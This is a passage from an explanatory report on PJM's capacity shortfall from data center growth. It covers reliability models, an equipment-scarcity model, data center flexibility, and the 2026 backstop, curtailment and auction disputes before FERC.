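| ReliabilityFirst | As early as the end of the decade |

NERC's figure for PJM and the auction results differ partly because they count different capacity. NERC includes existing plants and "Tier 1" projects, its category for the most advanced proposals. The auctions count only capacity that an owner has committed to provide. Many approved projects run late or never open, so NERC's method can make near-term supply look larger than it turns out to be. But an existing plant without a capacity commitment may still run during an emergency, so an auction shortfall can overstate the risk of power cuts.

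For 2027 and 2028, the auctions are better evidence of how much capacity PJM can rely on. NERC's assessment is more useful for judging the direction of the trend after 2028.

PJM also studies each coming summer. PJM (2026) found no reliability concerns for summer 2026, even with a load of 169,128 MW, which it expects demand to exceed in only about one summer in ten. This finding is consistent with the auctions, since PJM had just enough capacity for 2026/2027. It doesn't show that the region will be equally secure in summer 2028, when the load will be larger.

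None of these models can determine whether the forecast data centers will open. Running a simulation thousands of times captures the uncertainty about weather and plant failures, but if every run uses the same load forecast, an error in that forecast will also make the average wrong.

These models don't cover the risk of large data center loads suddenly disconnecting from the grid, because building more power plants to meet the one-in-ten standard would not prevent it. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused more than 3 GW of data center load to disconnect. The loss of demand raised the voltage across the region until operators restored normal conditions.

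### A model of scarce equipment

The reliability models assume a given supply of new plants. In August 2026, Liu and Mays of Cornell University studied what happens when a shortage of equipment such as turbines and transformers limits the number of new plants.

Their model has two regions that compete for the same equipment. They based one on PJM and the other roughly on New York. Developers build *x* megawatts of plants to sell capacity in the market, and data centers add *d* megawatts of peak load. A "bring your own capacity" rule can also require data centers to build *y* = *θd* megawatts of plants, where *θ* is 0 without the rule and 1 if they must match their full load. The total for both regions has a fixed limit:

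Sum of all new plants (*x* + *y*) ≤ 8,311 MW × (1 − *σ*)

The 8,311 MW is PJM's shortfall in the 2027/2028 auction, converted to installed capacity. The variable *σ* measures how scarce equipment is. At *σ* = 0.9, the two regions together can build only 831 MW.

Each region's capacity position, *Q*, determines its capacity price:

*Q* = existing capacity + *x* + *y* + (*D* − *d*) + (1 − *κ*)*d*

*D* is the new data center load, 5,000 MW for PJM, that planners have already included in the requirement. If some of it never arrives, the region has capacity to spare. *κ* is the share of a data center's load that counts toward the requirement. It is 1 for an ordinary data center and 0.8 for one that can cut a fifth of its use when supply is short.

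The model's central equation divides the cost of a new plant into parts:

*P* + *γ* = *C* + *μ*

*C* is the normal cost of new capacity, $5,500 per MW-month, and *μ* is the extra cost caused by scarce equipment. If a price limit keeps the capacity price, *P*, below the true cost, a data center that has to build its own plant pays the difference, *γ*.

Data centers keep opening until the next megawatt is worth no more to its owner than the capacity it requires. Liu and Mays assume that this value falls from $29,260 per MW-month for the first megawatt to zero at 5,000 MW. With the price at its assumed limit of $8,250, or about $271 per MW-day:

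5,000 MW × (1 − 8,250 ÷ 29,260) = about 3,590 MW of new data centers

### What a higher price achieves when equipment is scarce

Liu and Mays compared the limited price with one that reflects what power cuts cost customers, which they estimated at about $213,000 per undelivered MWh.

| Scarcity (*σ*) | Pricing | Price per MW-month | New data centers in PJM | New plants in PJM | New plants in both regions |
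|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Limited | $8,250 | 3,590 MW | 5,615 MW | 5,818 MW |
| 0.3 | Cost of power cuts | $13,104 | 2,795 MW | 5,444 MW | 5,818 MW |
| 0.9 | Limited | $8,250 | 3,590 MW | 628 MW | 831 MW |
| 0.9 | Cost of power cuts | $23,040 | 1,105 MW | 831 MW | 831 MW |

The higher price improves reliability mainly by discouraging data centers. It changes which region gets the equipment but adds no new plant capacity across the two regions combined. At *σ* = 0.3, PJM even ends up with fewer new plants because prices rise in New York as well.

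Most of the extra money goes to existing plants. At *σ* = 0.9, their owners in PJM would receive about $2.5 billion more a month, while the net benefit to society across both regions would be about $41 million. The $2.5 billion is a transfer from customers, not a loss to society, but it helps explain why governments limit prices.

This result follows largely from Liu and Mays's assumption of a fixed limit on equipment, which no price could raise. But manufacturers can expand their factories, and PJM's developers can outbid buyers elsewhere. The model also leaves out retirements, although owners can decide to keep old plants open when prices are higher. Its scarcity levels don't correspond to particular years, so the model can't predict when the shortage will end.

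The assumption of a fixed limit on equipment is most realistic over a short period. In PJM's simulation of the July 2026 auction without the price collar, customers would have paid $13.3 billion more for 76.8 MW of additional capacity. The assumption is much harder to defend over ten years.

Construction costs have already risen sharply. O'Leary compares the Guernsey gas plant in Ohio, which opened in 2023 at $907 per kilowatt, with the newly announced East Riverside gas plant in Pennsylvania, at $3,467. In the model, part of that increase would be *μ*, the cost of scarcity, but two projects are too few to estimate how large that part is.

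In the model, the "bring your own capacity" rule has no effect at *σ* = 0.5 or below, because data centers take over plants that developers would have built anyway. At *σ* = 0.9, the rule produces a net benefit of about $39 million a month, but only by cutting new data centers in PJM from 3,590 MW to 831 MW, the amount for which equipment is available. New York then gets no new plants. The rule also can't correct for growth in demand from homes and other businesses.

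### How much capacity flexible data centers could free

A data center that cuts its power use during a shortage reduces the need for capacity without a new turbine. Liu and Mays modeled data centers in PJM that can cut 20% of their peak load. The cuts would total 7 to 35 hours a year, according to a 2025 report they cite by Camus Energy, encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab.

For a 100 MW data center, 35 hours at 20 MW comes to 700 MWh, less than 0.1% of what it would use in a year at full power.

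Flexibility also makes it cheaper to open a data center, so more of them open. In the model, new data center load in PJM rises from 3,590 MW to 3,872 MW, but the part that needs capacity falls:

3,872 MW × 0.80 = 3,098 MW

The net reduction is 492 MW, about 14%. Without the additional data centers, it would have been 718 MW.

The estimate below applies the same 20% to PJM's forecast for 2028/2029 to show roughly how much flexibility could reduce the actual shortage. It uses that year's ratio of 0.9401 MW of accredited capacity per megawatt of peak load and assumes that no additional data centers open in response to the flexibility.

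| Data centers that take part | Load | Reduction in peak load | Accredited capacity freed | Share of the 6,831 MW shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the forecast | 21,470 MW | 4,294 MW | 4,037 MW | 59% |
| Only growth since July 2025 | 13,303 MW | 2,661 MW | 2,501 MW | 37% |

To close the whole gap, all data centers would need to be able to cut about 34% of their load. They might also have to do so for more than 35 hours, because PJM would call on them more often in a deeper shortage. Even so, the potential reduction is large compared with the 524.7 MW of new and upgraded generation in the July 2026 auction.

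How easily a data center can cut its power use depends partly on the kind of work it does. Training an AI model can take months at close to full power, but the operator controls the schedule. Mughees and colleagues note that operators generally can't postpone individual user requests without making the service too slow. A data center that mainly answers requests would have to use batteries or backup generators, or move the work elsewhere, to cut its grid use.

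Liu and Mays estimate that 20% flexibility would bring a benefit of $6 million to $20 million a month across both regions, depending on how scarce equipment is. They put the cost to data centers at an illustrative $1 million to $13.5 million, based on the market price of the lost computing. At the high end of that cost range, the benefit exceeds the cost only when equipment is very scarce.

Flexibility can also help with transmission limits. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (Kim, Dong and Xie, 2026) simulated data centers of 1 and 2 GW on an artificial model of the Texas grid. Those that reduced their load during four peak hours could connect at 9% to 21% more locations. The result doesn't transfer directly to PJM, whose lines and power plants are different.

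PJM would also need to make sure that data centers keep their promises. Under its existing rules, capacity that fails to perform in an emergency incurs a penalty for each hour, equal to one-thirtieth of the annual cost of new capacity. With the costs in the model, that is $2,200 per MW. PJM expected 0.54 emergency hours in 2026/2027:

0.54 × $2,200 = $1,188 per MW a year

A data center that falsely claimed to be flexible would save $99,000 per MW a year in capacity costs at the model's price limit. The expected penalty would equal that saving only if PJM had about 45 emergency hours a year. Liu and Mays therefore argue that PJM could not rely on its current penalties and would need to verify flexibility in other ways.

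## Rule changes tried in 2026 and what they could add by 2028

The quickest way to reduce PJM's shortage before June 2028 is for data centers to use less grid power when supply is tight. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to require that. The other main proposals would change who pays for capacity, but they rely largely on new power plants, few of which could open in time.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Possible effect before June 2028 |
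|---|---|---|
| New data centers bring their own power plants | The market monitor supports it, but PJM has not adopted it | Almost no new supply, but less firm demand |
| Backstop procurement | PJM refiled it on October 29 | A small amount of new supply |
| Curtailment of new data centers | FERC rejected most of it | Several thousand MW less demand in a shortage |
| Postponing the 2029/2030 auction | PJM refused, and consumer advocates appealed to FERC | None |

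### The monitor's plan for new data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, wants each new data center to bring its own new power plant, wait until PJM has enough supply, or accept curtailment. Its most detailed version of this proposal, *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (June 30, 2026), covers data centers that were not online on June 1, 2026.

The utility or supplier serving such a data center would have to make it sign a 15-year contract with the owner of a new plant. The plant would have to be in the same part of the grid and produce roughly as much power as the data center uses each hour. A solar farm alone would not qualify, but one with batteries could.

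The contract would cover the data center's load and a share of the region's reserves. At PJM's ratings for 2029/2030, a 100 MW data center would need about 92 MW of accredited capacity, which a 123 MW combined cycle gas plant could supply. The monitor would initially rate new plants by the breakdown records of similar ones, so the plant size needed could differ.

Data centers that didn't find a plant themselves could buy capacity in a separate auction:

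1. Each data center of 5 MW or more specifies how much capacity it needs and what it is willing to pay. PJM doesn't use a load forecast.
2. Developers offer 15 years of capacity from new plants.
3. The auction sets a single price in each area. If there aren't enough offers, the data centers with the highest bids get the capacity.
4. An algorithm matches plants with data centers, using as few contracts as possible.
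5. Each matched pair signs a contract that leaves other customers with none of the cost or risk.

The data center would pay the part of the plant's cost not covered by its sales of energy and ancillary services. For example, if a plant cost $650 per MW-day and earned $250, the data center would pay $400. If earnings rose to $350, the payment would fall to $300.

A data center without a plant from either route would face curtailment. PJM's regular auctions would cover only other customers and data centers already online, so new data centers would no longer raise the price for everyone else.

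The auction proposed by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, would add very little supply by June 2028. New plants take a long time to build, and the auction excludes two of the fastest ways to add capacity, which are upgrading existing plants and signing up customers who agree to cut demand. Monitoring Analytics wants these exclusions to stop owners from reclassifying existing capacity as new.

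The effect on firm demand could be much larger. PJM's forecast for 2028/2029 included 21,470 MW of data center load. The data center load online on June 1, 2026, was probably between the 8,167 MW that utilities measured in July 2025 and the 11,993 MW that PJM had forecast for summer 2026, so the rule would apply to roughly 9,500 to 13,300 MW of the 2028/2029 forecast. The shortage for that year corresponds to about 7,270 MW and would disappear if enough of these data centers waited or accepted curtailment.

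### Objections to the monitor's plan

The main drawback for data center companies is delay, because a company that had to wait for its gas plant could lose several years of business. The requirement to build in the same area would also limit its choice of sites.

The monitor argues that its plan is consistent with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which large cloud companies made and the White House published in March 2026. But a company can agree to pay for its own power supply without agreeing to delay its data center until that supply exists.

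Utilities and suppliers would have to enforce the contracts without being parties to them, and would face penalties if they failed. A utility could have trouble doing this if state law requires it to serve every customer in its territory. The monitor says its plan avoids a conflict with the states because the obligation would come from a FERC-regulated agreement among PJM's members. It cites *Hughes v. Talen*, a 2016 Supreme Court decision that recognized FERC's authority over capacity auctions.

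RTO Insider reported that FERC denied the monitor's complaint, which sought to establish that PJM can reject large customers it cannot serve. FERC said it was considering the issues in other cases.

PJM objects on reliability grounds. Paula Conboy, who chairs its board, warned in November that removing data center demand from an auction could reduce the capacity PJM secures. The warning has some merit, but the effect is small. In the monitor's reruns of the auctions for 2025/2026 through 2027/2028, including data centers increased the capacity PJM bought by no more than 1.7%. If the effect were 1%, excluding data centers would have reduced PJM's July 2026 purchase by about 1,400 MW.

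Conboy's argument becomes stronger over several years because lower prices could lead owners to close old plants. The monitor responds that the data centers' own contracts would pay for new plants. That works only if developers can build those plants, or if the data centers actually stay off the grid until developers can.

### How the backstop procurement would work

PJM chose to buy new capacity itself. In January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of the 13 states in PJM's region called for a backstop procurement, and PJM's board ordered one. Reliable Grid's May overview, *PJM Reforms In Progress* (2026), described an auction that would be held in 2027 if an earlier phase did not meet the region's needs.

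The board then moved the backstop reliability auction up to September 2026. Conboy said that waiting until 2027 "presents a heightened reliability risk" (Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September*).

PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) contains the two-part plan that the board approved on July 27. Charles River Associates would help data centers and developers find each other and negotiate private contracts, a process PJM expected to take six to nine months. Meanwhile, PJM would hold a central procurement to cover the 6,831 MW shortfall from the 2028/2029 auction.

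PJM would lower that target to account for new plants that already had contracts, new supply that states had approved, and large customers' commitments to cut demand. Utilities' lower load forecasts could shrink it further, to as little as 630 MW by one estimate.

The July plan differed from the monitor's auction in several ways:

| | Monitor's auction | PJM's July backstop plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of capacity | What individual data centers request, plus reserves | The 2028/2029 shortfall, minus new supply from other sources |
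| Eligible supply | New power plants only | New generating capacity and new demand response |
| Price | One clearing price in each area | Each winner receives its own bid |
| Who pays | The data center matched with the plant | Utilities and suppliers in areas with forecast load growth |
| If a data center is canceled | Its contract with the plant determines who pays | The area's share of the cost stays the same |

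PJM would pay winning projects for up to 15 years, from June 2028 through May 2043. A plant that opened on the last allowed date, June 1, 2032, would be paid for 11 years because the end date would not change.

PJM planned to choose projects with the earliest delivery year first, then the cheapest among them. Individual bids could exceed $555 per MW-day as long as the average stayed within that limit. For instance, PJM could accept 1,000 MW at $700 and 2,000 MW at $480, because the average would be about $553.

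The payments would only make up the difference between a project's bid and the regular auction price. Suppose that a plant with 500 MW of accredited capacity bids $600 and the regular auction clears at $325:

500 MW × ($600 − $325) × 365 = about $50 million a year

If the auction price later rose to $650, the developer would pay back about $9 million a year. This arrangement, called a contract for differences, gives the developer a predictable capacity price that banks can lend against.

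The developer would also take on risks. It would have to post about $66 million in collateral with its bid. If the 500 MW plant opened late, the developer would owe 20% of its bid price, or about $22 million a year, unless delays to grid upgrades were the only cause. PJM would cancel the commitment after three years.

At the $555 limit, buying the full 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year. That is about $573 million more than the same capacity would cost at a regular auction price of $325. For 630 MW, the additional cost would be about $53 million a year.

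### Who would pay for the backstop

PJM would divide the cost among areas based on each area's expected load growth between summer 2026 and summer 2028. It would then charge the utilities and suppliers in each area. The utility that delivers the power could assign the cost to new data centers.

For example, if PJM bought 3,000 MW and one area expected 20% of the growth, that area would be responsible for 600 MW. With an average bid of $555 per MW-day and an auction price of $325, the extra cost would be about $50 million a year. If the area's utility assigned all 600 MW to new data centers, other customers would pay none of this. If it assigned none, PJM would spread the cost across all customers in the area, including households.

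PJM acknowledged this weakness in its July plan, writing that where states had no rules for charging new data centers, it was "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned." When PJM filed the plan, Howland reported that PJM thought success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts.

The area's share would also stay fixed for the whole term. If half of its data centers never opened, its remaining customers would still have to cover the cost of 600 MW. The monitor objected that PJM's plan left other customers with the risk that the data centers or the power plants would never come online.

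Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that the backstop could cost customers as much as $562 million over the long term (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

Before PJM settled on a plan, one response in its *Stakeholder Feedback on Reliability Backstop Procurement Survey Responses with Attribution* (2026) argued that PJM should divide the costs in proportion to data centers' contribution to load, and opposed charging utilities and suppliers simply because they had bought less capacity than they needed. Another response in PJM's *Stakeholder Feedback on Reliability Backstop Procurement Survey Responses* (2026) warned against "shell games" in which existing plants qualify as new.

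### FERC's objections and the new timetable

FERC accepted the backstop plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Market Policy*, the commission ordered a hearing, based on written submissions, on three parts of the plan:

- How PJM would divide the costs.
- What a utility would owe if it took its transmission lines out of PJM. Under the July plan, a departing utility with a share of the backstop cost would have to pay the rest of it in advance.
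- How much collateral utilities and suppliers would have to post. PJM had proposed $1.5 million for each megawatt of their share, or $900 million for the 600 MW in the example above.

PJM had planned to start accepting bids the next day but had to postpone. The main issue was again how to divide the costs (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

The US Department of Energy also pressed PJM to protect other customers. In a rare filing at FERC, the department recommended tracking whether projects open or are "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). PJM could use that information to charge the customers it had bought new generation for. This would address the problem of fixed shares, but PJM could not recover money from a developer that had gone out of business.

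FERC had encouraged PJM to file a new proposal and skip the hearing, and PJM filed one on October 29. The new proposal fixed all three problems largely as FERC had suggested, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026). The consulting firm ICF found that the revised plan reduced the risks for utilities, Howland reported.

| | July plan | October plan |
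|---|---|---|
| Bidding | September 30 to October 21, 2026 | From March 1, 2027 |
| Winners | By December 2, 2026 | May 10, 2027 |
| Time from results to June 1, 2028 | 18 months | Less than 13 months |

Thirteen months is too short to build a gas plant or a typical large battery from scratch. PJM's July plan also gave winners no special route through the interconnection process. A new gas plant finished five years after the May 2027 results would open only weeks before the plan's 2032 deadline.

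The projects most likely to help by June 2028 are therefore batteries and plant upgrades that are already under way. They would qualify only if they had not sold capacity for 2028/2029 or earlier. If the projects would have opened anyway, the procurement would make their capacity available to PJM without causing anyone to build more.

Demand response could also start in time, but the July plan required companies that organize participating customers to identify the sites and show contracts for the entire 15-year term. Few businesses can be sure they will operate the same factory or data center for that long, so this rule would probably exclude much of the capacity that could start soonest.

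The backstop could help more in the early 2030s, when PJM expects much larger growth in demand. Its success will depend on whether a long-term price leads developers to build plants they would not otherwise build.

### The plan to curtail new data centers

PJM's other major proposal, which it calls "connect and manage," would have let new data centers connect before there was enough capacity for them. In return, the data centers would have agreed to cut their use of grid power before other customers when supply was short.

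The idea was part of the board's January plan. According to Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*, projects larger than 50 MW would get a faster connection if they brought their own generation and face curtailment if they relied entirely on the grid. Under the May version that Reliable Grid described, data centers could also avoid curtailment by taking part in the backstop.

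A 200 MW data center with no matching power plant would use the grid like any other customer on most days. If PJM expected a shortage on a cold January evening, it would call on the data center to cut its grid use before asking utilities to disconnect homes. The data center could switch to batteries or generators, move work to another region, or shut down some of its computers, all at its owner's expense.

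PJM could use curtailment without waiting for turbines or interconnection studies. It would need about 7,270 MW of curtailable load to offset the 2028/2029 shortage, or about 55% of the 13,303 MW of data center growth in its forecast since July 2025. This assumes the data centers could cut all of that load for as long as each shortage lasted, while Liu and Mays modeled a cut of only 20%.

The benefit would mostly be greater reliability rather than lower prices, because auctions have already set the capacity prices for 2027/2028 and 2028/2029. For later years, curtailable load would reduce auction prices only if PJM also excluded it from the reliability requirement.

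In October, ten days after suspending the backstop, FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan. FERC said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). It kept two small parts (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026).

The jurisdiction problem is that PJM runs the wholesale market, while states regulate the service a utility provides to a data center. The discrimination concern is that PJM would treat customers differently depending on whether they had new generation to match their demand. A new data center without it could lose power while an otherwise identical one next door stayed on the grid.

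There is a reasonable case for treating new data centers differently, since they account for most of the growth that PJM can't supply. But they may use the grid exactly as older ones do, and a data center that opened in 2027 is no longer new by the time a shortage occurs. A rule based on whether a customer chose cheaper, interruptible service would avoid much of this problem.

States could still make curtailment a condition of retail service. But each state would have to act separately, and a company could choose one with weaker rules. Voluntary agreements could also reduce demand by June 2028 if utilities offered enough in return, such as an earlier connection or lower charges.

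In November, PJM proposed studying power plants and large customers together, while other grid operators proposed rules on flexible load and bringing new capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC has rejected PJM's proposal but still has several other versions of these ideas to consider.

### The dispute over the 2029/2030 auction

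PJM plans to run the 2029/2030 capacity auction from December 9 to December 15, 2026. The price collar will keep the clearing price between $181.91 and $337.83 per MW-day. FERC extended the collar to limit price volatility while PJM considers broader reforms, as Troutman Energy Report explained in *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

State consumer advocates wrote to PJM on November 18 asking it to postpone the auction, as the monitor also wanted. They cited the cost to customers and argued that holding the auction in December would threaten reliability, Howland reported.

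PJM's board refused. Conboy wrote that PJM had set the date in November 2024 and that a last-minute delay "would be disruptive to the markets as a whole." She also called the price ceiling an important protection for customers.

On November 27, consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio took their request to FERC. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reported that, like the monitor, they want a separate auction for data center demand. They asked for a quick decision because FERC may not be able to order refunds or a rerun after the auction.

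PJM replied on November 30 that such a "sweeping change" was unsuitable for an emergency case that began less than two weeks before the auction. Its lawyers argued that uncertainty about data centers was no different from other uncertainties in its forecasts. The advocates noted that PJM would still have two and a half years before the delivery year and had held recent auctions with much less lead time. FERC's decision and the auction result were unknown as of December 5.

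The monitor's public estimate for this auction is simply "billions," but the collar makes it possible to calculate an upper limit. If PJM buys 138,318 MW, the same amount as in July, the difference between the highest and lowest possible prices would be:

138,318 MW × ($337.83 − $181.91) × 365 = about $7.9 billion

The total cost would be about $17.1 billion at the ceiling and $9.2 billion at the floor. Removing data centers would probably save somewhat less than the roughly $7.9 billion difference. The monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost to data centers. Its plan would also eliminate the floor, which could increase the savings.

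PJM's argument about uncertainty is less convincing than its argument about timing. All forecasts contain errors, but data centers account for most of the growth in this one, and a few large projects can change an area's demand by hundreds of megawatts. PJM already has separate evidence requirements for data centers. The timing argument is stronger because designing a new auction, deciding which data centers belong in it and giving sellers time to respond would take much longer than two weeks.

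A shorter postponement would let PJM use the load forecast it plans to publish in January, but the new forecast alone might not lower the price. PJM's planning model showed the gap growing by 1,277 MW between 2028/2029 and 2029/2030, which would bring it to about 8,100 MW if nothing else changed. The lowest estimate for the backstop implies a 6,170 MW reduction in the requirement. Even if the new forecast reduced the requirement by that much, PJM would still be about 1,900 MW short, and the price would remain at the ceiling unless sellers offered more capacity.

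Exelon, which owns ComEd and several other utilities in the region, asked FERC to order PJM to make a more permanent change and adopt a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the delivery year (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). By then PJM can see which data centers are open or nearly finished, so customers would be less likely to pay for capacity to serve data centers that don't exist.

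The disadvantage of a prompt auction is that developers would learn the price too late to build anything for that year. PJM would need another way to support new plants, such as the long-term contracts in the backstop or the monitor's separate auction. PJM could combine a prompt auction for existing capacity with long-term contracts for new plants, but customers would need rules to ensure that data centers paid for the contracts signed to supply them.
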